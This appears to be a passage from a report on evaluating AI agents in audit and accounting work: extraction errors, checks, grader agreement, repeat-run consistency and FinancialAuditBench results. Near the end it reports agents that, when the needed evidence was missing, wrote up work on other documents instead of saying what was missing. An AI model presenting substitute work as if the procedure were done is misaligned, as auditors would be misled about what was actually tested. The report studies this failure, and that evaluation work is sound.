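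Such faults can be easy to fix once someone finds the cause. When Gómez and Sánchez added three worked examples from other layouts to the instructions, Gemini's F1 score rose from 78.4% to as much as 97.6%. Adjusting the randomness settings changed the score by less than one point.

Most models that Ji and colleagues tested did worse on Chinese documents than on English ones, so a company's errors may concentrate in one foreign subsidiary. Faded print and crooked scans can also concentrate errors in invoices from a particular office or scanner. A random sample may miss such a group entirely, as it may miss any rare kind of task.

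Long tables cause a different kind of repeated error, in which the agent stops early or loses its place when the table continues on the next page. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark from LlamaIndex, tested systems on 370 business documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than fifty. Its output could be missing many rows even if every value it returned was correct.

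A single misunderstanding can also cause errors in many fields of one document. *ExtractBench Pro* includes a list of investments followed by several amendments, with a note that an amendment marked as a restatement replaces all earlier tables. An agent that overlooks the last restatement gets 308 of 3,986 fields wrong. Similarly, an agent that overlooks an invoice note such as "all prices per hundred units" could get the price wrong on every line.

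### Checks that need no correct answer

A company can catch some of these errors without knowing the right values, because the figures on an invoice have to agree with one another and with the company's own records.

| Check | What it compares | Errors it can catch | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line arithmetic | Quantity × unit price with the line total | A misread quantity or price | A wrong description or date |
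| Tax and totals | The sum of the lines with the net total, and net plus tax with the gross total | A missing line, or net and gross the wrong way round | The wrong tax rate, if the supplier used it throughout |
| Three-way match | Invoice, purchase order and goods receipt | An overcharge or a short delivery | A difference within the tolerance, or a false receipt |
| Supplier master data | Name, tax number and bank account with the company's supplier records | A misread account number or an unknown supplier | A bank account that a fraudster has already changed in the records |
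| Duplicates | Supplier, invoice number and amount with earlier invoices | A second copy of the same invoice | A second copy with a new or misread number |

These checks work best in documents with many related sums. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) describes a method that checks totals at six levels of government accounts, so a wrong figure at a lower level may show up as a mismatch with the totals above it.

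Some fields contain check digits that help expose misread characters. Berghaus and colleagues found that models struggled most with international bank account numbers (IBANs) on the clean invoices, often confusing a zero with the letter O or U. An IBAN contains two check digits, so a short calculation catches nearly all such mistakes before the company pays.

Extracted invoice data can pass consistency checks and still be wrong. In Yashwant and colleagues' test, LlamaExtract passed 93% of the checks, such as whether net plus tax plus rounding equals gross. Those checks cover only amounts, so they miss a wrong date or supplier name. Jin and colleagues found that format and arithmetic rules added little to their error detection, because most of the models' wrong answers were well-formed values and the documents had no identifiers with check digits.

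Some errors pass all five checks in the table. The agent may mistake the due date for the invoice date, charge equipment to an expense account, record the cost in the wrong year, or follow an outdated approval limit. In each case, the sums agree, the goods arrived, the supplier is genuine, and the invoice is new.

### Whether confidence scores find the errors

A company could instead ask the model how sure it is of each value and have staff check the doubtful ones. Jin and colleagues tested this with two models on three sets of documents. The stated confidence separated right values from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

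In one case, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned the document's print date instead of its issue date, with a stated confidence of about 94%. In another, it confused the sender with the customer, at a stated confidence of about 95%. Asking the model the same question five times did not help much (0.54 to 0.73), because a model that misreads a layout tends to give the same wrong answer each time.

Evidence from outside the model works better. Jin and colleagues combined the model's confidence with other signals, including the sharpness of the print, the value's position compared with similar past documents, and agreement with a second model. On the DocILE invoices, this raised AUROC from at most 0.74 to about 0.92. Kumar, who works for the software company Perfios, also used DocILE and had one model read each document twice, once field by field and once listing whatever stood out. Disagreement between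 the readings, combined with signals from the page, gave an AUROC of 0.93, although the test covered only 267 fields.

Even with these scores, people still have to do much of the work. When Jin and colleagues aimed for an error rate of at most 5% among the values the system accepted by itself, it accepted 28% of the DocILE fields, compared with less than 1% when it used the models' own confidence. An error rate of 5% is also more than twice the 2% per field that, in the earlier calculation, left a quarter of the invoices with a mistake.

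The scores are least dependable on unfamiliar documents. Harikrishnan and colleagues, at the AI services company Quantiphi, trained a confidence score on invoices and other business documents, then tested it on two new kinds of form. Its AUROC for extracted values fell from 0.94 to 0.61 on notices of large shareholdings and to 0.78 on registration forms for foreign agents. Labelling about 120 fields from the new forms recovered much of the loss in the separate score for locations. A company that gains a new group of suppliers would therefore need to retest its scores before relying on any threshold.

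### A January invoice for December services

Suppose a company's financial year ends on 31 December. On 12 January, a maintenance contractor sends an invoice for £60,000 plus £12,000 VAT, for work it did in December. The agent reads all 15 fields correctly, including the invoice date, and is rightly confident in each one. It then wrongly records the £60,000 as a January expense.

The arithmetic is right, the contractor is in the supplier records, the invoice isn't a duplicate, and the amount agrees with the purchase order. Services have no delivery note, so a manager confirms in January that the contractor has finished the work, and the three-way match passes. An agent that processed the invoice this way would score 100% on it in any of the benchmarks above.

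Recording the expense in the new year is a cutoff error, because the company used the service in December. Its accountants should record a £60,000 expense on 31 December and an equal accrued liability, which is a debt for something the company has received but not yet been billed for. When the invoice arrives, they should set it against that liability instead of recording a new expense. The error makes the old year's profit before tax £60,000 too high and the new year's £60,000 too low. If the auditors have set materiality at £50,000, it is a material misstatement.

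The mistake is hard to spot because the total over the two years is correct and the contractor receives the right amount. An auditor might find it by examining payments made soon after the year end, as in the search for unrecorded debts that Boston and colleagues used for their test cases. The company could catch it earlier by having the agent extract the service period as a separate field and flag any invoice whose service period falls before the month of the entry. Neither the seven fields in Berghaus and colleagues' scanned invoices nor the 19 in Jin and colleagues' test include a service period.

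That rule works when the invoice gives the dates of the work. If the description is only "maintenance, phase 2", the agent has to look for the dates in the contract, the contractor's timesheets or the manager's emails. It also has to check whether the December accounts already include an estimate of the cost, because recording the full invoice on top of that estimate would count the expense twice.

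The answer is less clear if the work ran from 15 December to 14 January. Seventeen of those 31 days fall in the old year, so splitting the cost evenly by day would put about £32,900 there. But if the contractor did most of the work in an emergency repair on 20 December, more of the cost should go in the old year. Without timesheets, two careful accountants could reasonably choose different amounts.

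## Scoring work when the correct answer is missing, late or disputed

If two careful accountants can divide the cost of the same repair differently, an evaluator can't fairly mark an agent wrong for disagreeing with one of them. Other audit and finance questions have a right answer that nobody will know for months or years. Before scoring an agent on such work, the evaluator has to decide what kind of correct answer, if any, each output can be checked against.

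### Four kinds of answer

Some answers can be checked immediately. For example, software can test whether the lines of every invoice add up to its total, at almost no cost.

Other answers can be checked only later. A bank finds out whether a borrower defaults only over the life of the loan. One default doesn't show that the credit memo was wrong, because a loan with a 2% chance of default will sometimes default, so the bank has to judge many forecasts together. If an agent gives each of 1,000 loans a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect about 20 defaults. Sixty would suggest that the estimates were too low, although a recession could also push many borrowers into default at once. The bank also doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted.

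Auditors face a similar delay. A company restates its accounts when it discovers that figures it has published were wrong, which suggests that the auditors missed something. *The State of Audit Quality Perspectives and Empirical Evidence* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) finds that US audit quality seems to have reached historically high levels, judged by the rate of material restatements. But a company restates only if somebody finds the error, so a low rate could also mean that some errors remain hidden.

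Expert agreement settles some questions. Suppose a company spends £9,000 on a factory roof. The cost is an expense if the work was a repair, or part of an asset if it was an improvement. Accountants who know what the builders did will usually classify the cost the same way, so an evaluator can ask several of them and compare the agent's answer with theirs.

Finally, some questions have a range of defensible answers. One example is the size of an impairment, which is a write-down of an asset that is worth less than its value in the books. Suppose the books show a factory at £10 million, and its real worth depends on cash flows over the next ten years. One accountant may value it at £8.5 million and write off £1.5 million, while another may value it at £9.2 million and write off £0.8 million. Both can give good reasons, but an agent that writes off nothing because it assumes sales will grow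 by 30% a year probably can't justify its answer.

| Kind of answer | Example | What an evaluator can score | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | The total of an invoice | Right or wrong, on every output | At once |
| Checkable later | A loan default or a restatement | The evidence at once, and many forecasts together once the outcomes are known | Months or years later |
| Settled by expert agreement | Repair or improvement | Whether the agent matches the answer that several experts reach | After the experts have judged the case |
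| Open to a range | An impairment estimate | Arithmetic, sources and method, and whether the estimate falls in an accepted range | After experts have set the range |

A single workpaper may need several of these methods. In the factory's impairment test, software can check the sums and trace past sales to the accounts, while only the forecasts and the final value need to be scored against a range.

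### How far experts agree

Studies that give professionals the same case show how wide the range of answers can be. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 137 valuation models of 65 companies, with two or three independent models of each company. Valuation models are the spreadsheets in which financial analysts forecast a company's results and work out what its shares are worth. The study graded each analyst's model as if another analyst's model of the same company were the answer key.

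Each comparison covered up to nine quantities, including forecast revenue, which had to match within 5%, and the share price, within 10%. The median score across 108 comparisons was 0.33, so the typical professional would have failed two thirds of the test. The median was also 0.33 for models built from the same year's data, so differences in timing don't explain the low scores. When Lu and colleagues made the tolerances four times as wide, a third of the comparisons still scored below 0.70.

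Analysts agreed most on quantities they could look up. Their figures for the risk-free rate, which they can largely read from market prices, matched in 66% of comparisons, and their figures for next year's revenue matched in 47%. The discount rate, which converts future cash into today's money, matched within half a percentage point in only 13%, and the median difference was 1.47 points. Raising the discount rate by that much, from 8% to 9.47%, cuts the value of an asset that earns £1 million a year forever from £12.5 million to about £10.6 million.

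Insurance staff also disagree more than their managers expect. In 2015 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave a series of cases to 48 underwriters (the staff who price insurance) at one large company, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *our big problem noise*. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that their prices for identical policies differed by a median of 55%, and that claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims differed by a median of 43%. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 executives in various industries how much expert judgements would vary, the median answer was 10%.

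In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman recommends a noise audit, in which an organization gives the same realistic problem to employees who do interchangeable work and asks each for a precise answer, such as a dollar amount. An audit firm could do this with several impairment cases before it tests an agent. If its own managers differ by 20%, it has little reason to fail an agent that differs from one of them by 10%.

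Experts agree much more when they mark an answer against written checks than when they have to come up with the figures themselves, as the analysts in Lu and colleagues' study did. Benchek and colleagues had three experts mark AI models' accounting work on 1,687 checks, and all three gave the same mark on 89.2% of them. Those experts were deciding whether a model had produced the figure in the rubric, so their agreement doesn't show that other experts would have put the same figure there.

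### Cohen's kappa

A percentage of agreement can also look impressive when it means very little. Suppose two reviewers each flag 2% of invoices entirely at random. They will agree on about 96% of the invoices, because they both leave nearly all of them unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the random reviewers would score about 0. Fleiss' kappa serves the same purpose for three or more raters.

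In *FDE-Bench*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 49 business projects, such as truck loading and credit scoring, in which the agent could question a customer played by a language model. Two experts then checked 1,303 of the customer's answers to see whether the case information supported them.

| Label | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1,250 (95.93%) | 1,179 (90.48%) |
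| Uncertain | 51 (3.91%) | 117 (8.98%) |
| Contradicted | 2 (0.15%) | 7 (0.54%) |

The experts agreed on 92.10% of the answers, but both marked nearly everything as supported, so they would have agreed on about 87% by chance. Chance agreement is the product of the two experts' shares for each label, summed over the three labels. "Supported" contributes 0.9593 × 0.9048, or 0.868, and the other two labels add less than 0.004, for a total of about 0.8716. Kappa is then (0.9210 − 0.8716) / (1 − 0.8716), or 0.385.

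In the published counts, the experts gave different labels to 103 answers, and in 98 of these cases exactly one of them chose "uncertain". They therefore disagreed mostly about whether they had enough information to judge an answer, and in only five cases about whether it was right. Leaving out the uncertain labels raises agreement to 99.57% but lowers kappa to 0.285, because so few "contradicted" labels remain that the five disagreements have a large effect on it.

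Kappa therefore depends on how common problems are as well as how often the raters agree. The same two experts checked 120 cases in which software had converted an agent's work into a format for scoring. They agreed on 91.67% of these, almost the same percentage as before, but kappa was 0.77. Li and colleagues had deliberately included more problem cases in this sample, so the labels were more varied. Most entries in a company's books are correct, so an audit firm that tests its reviewers on a random sample is likely to get a low kappa even if the reviewers are competent. The firm would learn more by adding difficult cases and reporting the counts for each label.

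### When the answer key is wrong

An answer that everyone accepts as correct may also be wrong. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, includes tasks such as changing airline bookings and issuing refunds. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 check by Cuadron and colleagues, who found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some tasks had a wrong expected answer and others had ambiguous instructions.

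Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on all 50 tasks with their results on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy was significantly higher on the sound tasks, and calibration (how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate) also improved for many agents. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if its solution is marked as a failure because the answer key is wrong.

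Suppose an accounting agent gets 95% of its answers right and states 95% confidence. If 10% of the answer key is wrong and the agent never makes the same mistakes as the key, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%. The agent is perfectly calibrated but looks overconfident by 9.5 percentage points, so the firm may have staff check its answers unnecessarily.

Consistency did not reliably improve on the tasks without errors, possibly because an agent that gives the same correct answer to a flawed task five times is marked wrong all five times, and so looks just as consistent. Accuracy may have risen partly because the remaining tasks were easier, which would happen if complicated tasks are more likely to contain errors.

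An error in the answer key can also raise an agent's score. If a firm takes its answers from last year's files and those files contain a mistake, an agent that copies last year's treatment gets credit for repeating it. The firm should have an expert recheck the key wherever the agent disagrees with it, along with a sample of cases where they agree. If the expert rechecks only the disagreements, the firm will correct only the errors that lower the agent's score.

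### How experts write a rubric

Long tasks have no single answer to compare, so evaluators score them with a list of separate checks. In Benchek and colleagues' project, 42 accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience wrote the tasks, solved them and then wrote the rubrics, which averaged 13.7 checks each. Each check had to be limited to one fact, make sense by itself and cover only what the task required. Experts could allow a small range for rounding, so a check for the December maintenance invoice might be that the agent records an accrued liability of between £59,999 and £60,001.

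These checks apply only to the final answer, so they don't penalize an agent for using an unusual but valid method. However, an agent can also pass because two of its mistakes cancel out, which would not be acceptable in an audit file.

Huang and colleagues had a senior auditor write example rubrics for the main audit areas. An AI model extended these to the other tasks, and licensed accountants revised the checks after comparing them with several models' work. Each workpaper has about ten checks, which cover selected items rather than every cell, as reviews in audit firms do. Huang and colleagues point out that a workpaper can pass every check and still contain errors elsewhere.

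Huang and colleagues also limited scoring to parts of the workpapers with well-defined answers, so the rubrics largely avoid contested judgements. A senior auditor settled disagreements over the reference answers. Huang and colleagues give no agreement statistics because the auditors developed much of the material through discussion, so readers can't tell how often the auditors initially disagreed.

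Some qualities are hard to turn into checks. Huang and colleagues noticed that agents wrote in fragments and explained at length how they reached an answer, but were less clear about what the evidence meant. They suggest that future tests also score clarity. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), which tested AI models on financial modelling, human graders disagreed mostly about whether someone else could verify and maintain the spreadsheet, and rarely about the numbers.

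### Using an AI grader

Experts rarely have time to mark thousands of outputs, so evaluators often have an AI grader apply the rubric. In Benchek and colleagues' system, software sends the grader the task, one check and the agent's final answer, but not the steps the agent took. The grader returns "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. The software repeats this for every check and calculates the share of checks met.

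In *FrontierFinance*, giving an AI grader a clear rubric raised the correlation between its scores and experts' scores from 0.204 to 0.627. Precisely worded criteria may also help. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which covered research questions rather than finance, had two AI graders score 26 answers. The graders agreed most on whether an answer combined at least two papers, which can be counted, and least on the most general criterion. The study did not reword the same criterion to test whether the wording caused the difference.

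Several studies have compared how AI graders and experts score professional work. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) used three financial analysts and three AI graders to mark financial research reports. *PRBench* (2025) covers high-stakes professional questions, and *FinTrace* (2026) covers long financial tasks in which a model uses tools.

| Study | Work graded | Agreement between experts | Agreement of AI graders with experts |
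|---|---|---|---|
| Benchek and colleagues | 1,687 checks on accounting work | 92.8% | 97.1%, with the majority vote |
| Lu and colleagues | 460 judgements of valuation work | 89.4% | 86.7%, with the consensus |
| *FinResearchBench II* | 4,052 checks on research reports | κ = 0.622 | κ = 0.694 |
| *PRBench* | Answers to 101 tasks | κ = 0.589 | κ = 0.535 to 0.605 |
| *FinTrace* | Quality of final answers | 0.567 | 0.720, with the average score |

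AI graders seem to agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, and sometimes better. This is partly due to how the studies measure agreement. *FinTrace* compares the grader with the average of two people's scores, which evens out differences in how strict they are. If one expert gives an answer 6 out of 10 and another gives it 8, a grader that gives it 7 matches their average exactly, while the experts are two points apart. A majority vote has a similar effect. But averaging can't fully explain the result, because *FinResearchBench II* also found higher agreement when it compared raters in pairs.

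AI graders agree with experts less often on work that requires more judgement. In Lu and colleagues' test, the AI grader matched the experts on 91.2% of nearly mechanical items but only 82.9% of valuation items. In *ICBCBench* (2026), experts judging financial reports disagreed with AI graders in 27.1% of head-to-head comparisons, even after filtering of the human judgements to limit inconsistencies. The experts disagreed with one another even more often.

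A grader's small errors on individual checks add up over a whole piece of work. Benchek and colleagues' grader failed 21 of the 820 checks that experts had passed, or 2.6%. If such errors were independent, a perfect piece of work with 14 checks would have about a 30% chance of failing at least one. Strict scoring, which requires work to pass every check, is therefore much more sensitive to grader errors than partial credit. Evaluators can correct for a grader's error rate if experts have marked enough of the same work.

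### Biases in AI graders

AI graders may be stricter than people. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which concerns research plans rather than financial accounts, compared three AI graders with expert annotators on 100 samples. When the experts said a plan failed a check, the graders agreed 89–98% of the time. They agreed less often when the experts said a plan passed, probably because the experts were more willing to accept partial answers.

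Some graders are also stricter than others. Lu and colleagues normally used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader. When they switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, scores on the judged items fell by 5 points out of 100. A firm that changed graders between two quarterly tests could mistake such a fall for a decline in its agent's performance.

A grader may also favour work by models from its own developer, a bias called self-preference. Lu and colleagues had reason to check for this, because their grader and the two highest-scoring agents in their test were all Claude models. When an OpenAI model graded the work instead, scores fell by 5.2 points for Claude models and 4.8 points for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The OpenAI grader also ranked Claude Fable 5 above OpenAI's own model. Benchek and colleagues found no sign that their grader inflated any model's scores.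 These results are reassuring for rubric-based grading, but they don't cover every grader or task.

AI graders can also give higher scores to longer answers, or to whichever of two answers they read first. A firm can test for this by padding an answer with harmless text, or reversing the order of the two answers, to see whether the score changes. Repeated grading shows how stable the scores are. Lu and colleagues took the majority of five votes on each item, and only 2.2% of the results changed when they repeated the whole process. But repetition doesn't remove a bias that affects all five votes.

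### Handling disputed cases

The simplest safeguard is to have two or three experts judge a case without seeing the agent's answer or one another's. If they discuss the case first, the firm learns what they settled on but not how much they disagreed.

Disagreement among AI graders can help find the cases that need more experts. In *FinResearchBench II*, the three AI graders disagreed on 616 items, and the human analysts also disagreed on 60.2% of these. The benchmark favours a smaller set of checks on which graders agree, which makes its scores easier to reproduce. But a firm that dropped every disputed check would remove much of the judgement it wanted to test.

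When experts disagree, a senior colleague can decide the case and write down why. Written reasons make it easier to treat similar cases the same way, or to revise old decisions if the accounting rules change. The firm should also keep the original judgements. In *Arya Forge* (2026), two AI reviewers built on the same model assessed 200 records of financial data. One labelled 151 of them useful and the other 128, and the study kept both sets of labels instead of merging them.

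For estimates, experts can set an accepted range before they see the agent's answer. Lu and colleagues built ranges from professional models and gave partial credit to values just outside them. They tested each industry's ranges on professional models they had not used to build them. The ranges accepted 80.8% of the professionals' values. When the researchers shifted values by three times the typical disagreement between analysts, the ranges rejected 85.4% of them, but they rejected only 66.1% when the shift was two times the typical disagreement. Wider ranges would accept more of the professionals' values, but also more of the shifted ones.

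Checking each estimate against an accepted range won't reveal a consistent bias in one direction. Suppose a company has ten factories like the one above, each with an accepted write-down of £0.8 million to £1.5 million. An agent that always chooses £0.8 million passes every time, but its total is £3.5 million below the sum of the midpoints. The evaluator should therefore also check where in the range the agent's estimates fall across many cases.

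Scoring the evidence, reasoning and conclusion separately also helps. Huang and colleagues found agents that checked customer payments against a report prepared by the client when they should have used a bank statement. The amounts may have been right, but the evidence was weak because the client could have made the same mistake in both records. A separate score for evidence would show this weakness. Separate scores also let a bank assess the evidence in a credit memo long before it knows whether the borrower will repay.

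Sometimes the correct answer is that the documents provided don't contain enough evidence. Huang and colleagues found that agents tended not to leave items open. When a procedure required transactions from after the year end and the file contained none, some agents documented work on the current year's transactions instead. A good test includes cases with missing evidence and gives credit for saying what is missing. It should also count how often an agent leaves open a question it could have answered, because otherwise an agent could score well by never giving an answer.

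Evaluators may lack evidence too, for instance because a log is incomplete. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes software that marks such results as unscored rather than failed, leaves them out of the average and counts them separately. Readers need that count to interpret the average. If an agent gets 95% of 600 scored tasks right and another 400 are unscored, its accuracy on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

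### When the experts agree but are wrong

These methods rely heavily on expert agreement, but experts can agree on a wrong answer. Davis (2000) studied this problem in *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks*, using a task in which auditors estimate how often errors occur. Auditors were already known to have low to moderate accuracy on that task.

Adding experts helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose three experts independently answer a yes-or-no question. If each has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35% of the time, which is worse than one expert alone. Independence is also hard to achieve. Auditors who trained at the same firm and read the same file from last year may make the same mistake, and so may two AI reviewers built on the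 same model.

Ranges based on professional practice have the same weakness. Lu and colleagues gave their test to 55 people. Senior analysts averaged 88.3 points, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The test clearly measures something that comes with experience, but it doesn't show that the senior analysts' valuations were closer to what the companies turned out to be worth.

A firm can measure its experts' accuracy by mixing cases with known answers into their work, such as documents with planted errors or old loans whose outcomes the experts don't know. If a panel finds only 60% of the planted cutoff errors, its agreement on real cutoff cases is weak evidence that the answers are right. The firm can also bring in outside experts and review earlier decisions when a borrower defaults or a company restates its accounts. Later events are a less certain guide for impairments, because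 a factory that sells for £7 million may have been worth £9 million before its main customer closed.

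## How well and how consistently agents complete audit and accounting work

Even with a sound answer key, one good result doesn't show that an agent can repeat it. Evaluators must run each task several times to find out, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that agent benchmarks typically report a single run.

### Two agents with the same average

pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k separate runs. If the agent has probability p of succeeding on a task and the runs are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability pᵏ. The figure for a whole test is the average over its n tasks:

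pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + pₙᵏ) / n

pass@k looks similar but is the probability of at least one success in k runs. It suits work in which people can easily recognise a failed attempt and throw it away, such as computer code that has to pass automatic tests. An auditor with eight versions of a workpaper would have to check them all to find the correct one, so pass^k is usually closer to what an audit firm needs to know.

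Rabanser and colleagues also measure outcome consistency, which is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's probability of success on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

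Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. Agent A has an 80% chance on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on eight tasks in ten and never on the other two.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |
| pass@8 | Almost 100% | 80% |

Staff could take over agent B's two weak tasks, but they would have to check all of agent A's work. Agent A can do every task, though, so running it again may help if the firm can tell that the first attempt failed.

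Consistency has to be read alongside the success rate, because an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1 for consistency. Agents also look more consistent than they are when each task is run only a few times. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because chance alone sometimes produces four or five identical results. Agent A would score about 0.49.

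### What repeated runs show about agents in general

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks that involve searching the web and working with files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had no known errors. Each model attempted each task five times. They set the temperature (how randomly a model chooses its words) to zero where the model allowed it.

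The results still varied from run to run. One reason is that a busy server may group its calculations differently, which changes how it rounds numbers. Outcome consistency was modest at best for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs differ more because these models can solve a task in more ways.

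Agents tended to choose the same kinds of steps in each run but take them in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied, especially on GAIA. The changing order is inconvenient for auditors even when the answer is right, because a reviewer who has traced the agent's reasoning in one run may have to start again for the next.

The researchers also paraphrased each instruction five times, and some models became noticeably less successful. An audit firm that tests an agent with one carefully written instruction may therefore get better results than its staff will when they phrase requests in their own words. Most models coped well with deliberate technical faults, such as a tool that returned an error.

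Neither benchmark includes audit work, although wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations in the airline tasks. The study also used only one software framework per benchmark. It is good evidence that inconsistency is widespread, but an audit firm can't use it to predict how consistent an agent will be on cutoff tests.

### Completing audit workpapers

For *FinancialAuditBench*, published in September 2026, Huang and colleagues created audit files for six invented companies in manufacturing and staffing services. The companies have an average of 179 files each, including ledgers, invoices, bank confirmations and planning documents.

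The files for one company have to agree with one another, so software generates them from a network of about 250 linked variables. For example, it picks an industry, draws annual revenue and a ratio of payroll to revenue from ranges for that industry, and multiplies the two to get annual payroll. Some of the ranges come from real audits, and Huang and colleagues added random noise to those statistics, which strictly limits what anyone could learn about a particular client. Auditors spent more than 1,100 hours on the benchmark, partly on checking the files for implausible details.

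In each of the 45 completion tasks, an agent fills in one workpaper, such as the test of a company's cash or payroll. It receives the company's files, the audit plan, the assessed risks and a blank template that lists the procedures to perform. It can run commands to read and edit the files but can't ask the client for anything. Eleven models each attempted every task eight times, for a total of 3,960 runs.

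A workpaper gets a strict pass if it meets every check in its rubric, which averages about ten checks. Partial credit is the share of checks met. The table shows seven of the eleven models. Its last column, outcome consistency, is calculated from the published results as 4 × pass^2 − 4 × pass^1 + 1 and is accurate to about 0.02.

| Model | Partial credit | Strict pass | pass^8 | pass@8 | Outcome consistency |
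|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.84% | 69.17% | 44% | 87% | 0.63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.81% | 65.83% | 31% | 82% | 0.61 |
| Grok 4.6 | 91.12% | 47.22% | 18% | 64% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.41% | 44.17% | 18% | 64% | 0.55 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.95% | 43.61% | 13% | 76% | 0.42 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.01% | 28.89% | 0% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.88% | 27.50% | 18% | 44% | 0.78 |

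Small error rates compound across checks, as they do across the fields on an invoice, and this accounts for most of the gap between partial credit and strict passes for Opus 5.5. An agent with a 95.84% chance of meeting each of ten independent checks meets all ten with a probability of 0.9584¹⁰, or about 65%. With ten checks per workpaper, the failing workpapers would have missed only one or two checks each. Those misses may still be serious, because the rubric gives a missed conclusion the same weight as a missed detail.

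Opus 5.5's failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. Its score falls from 69.17% to 44.44% when it has to succeed in all eight runs of a task (pass^8). If it had the same 69.17% chance on every task, its pass^8 would be 0.6917⁸, or about 5%.

According to the published rates, Opus 5.5 passed 20 of the 45 tasks in all eight runs and failed six in all eight. On the other 19, it passed 89 of 152 attempts, or 59%. These 19 tasks would cause a firm the most trouble, because one success would be weak evidence that the next attempt would succeed. Even passing all eight runs doesn't guarantee future success, since an agent with a 95% chance of passing a task would pass it eight times in a row about two thirds of the time.

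GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differ in the same way as agents A and B, but to a lesser degree. Their strict pass rates differ by less than one point, but Astra could do more of the tasks and was less dependable on them. Astra passed 34 tasks at least once and six every time, while Sol passed 29 at least once and eight every time.

Consistency alone is not a reliable measure of quality. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest strict pass rate of the eleven models but was the most consistent, because it failed 25 of the 45 tasks in every run. The number of tasks it completed in all eight runs was still higher than Astra's.

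The ranking also depends on how much reasoning each model is set to do. Most models in the main test, including Opus 5.5 and Astra, ran at medium effort. When Huang and colleagues varied the setting for Astra, its strict pass rate rose from 23.61% at low effort to 71.11% at maximum effort, slightly above Opus 5.5's rate at medium effort. Each Astra run at maximum effort cost $8.27 and took about 25 minutes, compared with $3.30 and 11 minutes for Opus 5.5. An audit firm that changes this setting to save money should therefore test its agent again.

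### Which workpapers agents get wrong

The type of workpaper made an even larger difference. The strict pass rates below are averages over all eleven models.

| Workpaper | Estimated time for an auditor | Median time for an agent | Average strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal-entry completeness | 2–4 hours | 7 minutes | 94.51% |
| Accounts payable | 4–6 hours | 9 minutes | 68.18% |
| Cash | 3–5 hours | 8 minutes | 56.06% |
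| Fixed assets | 2–4 hours | 8 minutes | 54.17% |
| Debt | 3–5 hours | 8 minutes | 52.08% |
| Journal-entry risk testing | 6–10 hours | 12 minutes | 16.86% |
| Revenue | 8–12 hours | 10 minutes | 7.58% |
| Accounts receivable | 6–10 hours | 12 minutes | 4.17% |

Agents did best on journal-entry completeness, the check that the client has handed over every entry in its books. Much of this work is matching totals. They did worst on accounts receivable (the money customers owe), revenue, and picking out journal entries that show signs of error or fraud. These three workpapers take auditors the longest, so the agents were least dependable where they could save the most time. Auditing standards also generally require auditors to presume a risk of fraud in revenue.

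Opus 5.5 did better than the average but was weakest in the same areas. It met 87.60% of the checks on revenue and 89.43% on accounts receivable, compared with at least 95.82% in each of the other six. A firm could reasonably start with the workpapers at the top of the table, though it would save less time on them. The time estimates also leave out senior review and corrections.

Auditors compared some of the agents' workpapers with reference versions and found four recurring kinds of failure:

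- **Missed knock-on effects.** An agent added figures to a table without considering how they affected the rest of the workpaper. In some cases, the column total then included amounts that did not belong in it.
- **Incomplete searches.** An agent opened the most obvious document, such as a schedule of shipments around the year end, and concluded that the details it needed were unavailable. The full shipping log contained them.
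- **Weak evidence.** An agent relied on the client's own records when a bank statement was available.
- **Unwillingness to leave an item open.** An agent wrote up work on other documents when the ones it needed were missing.

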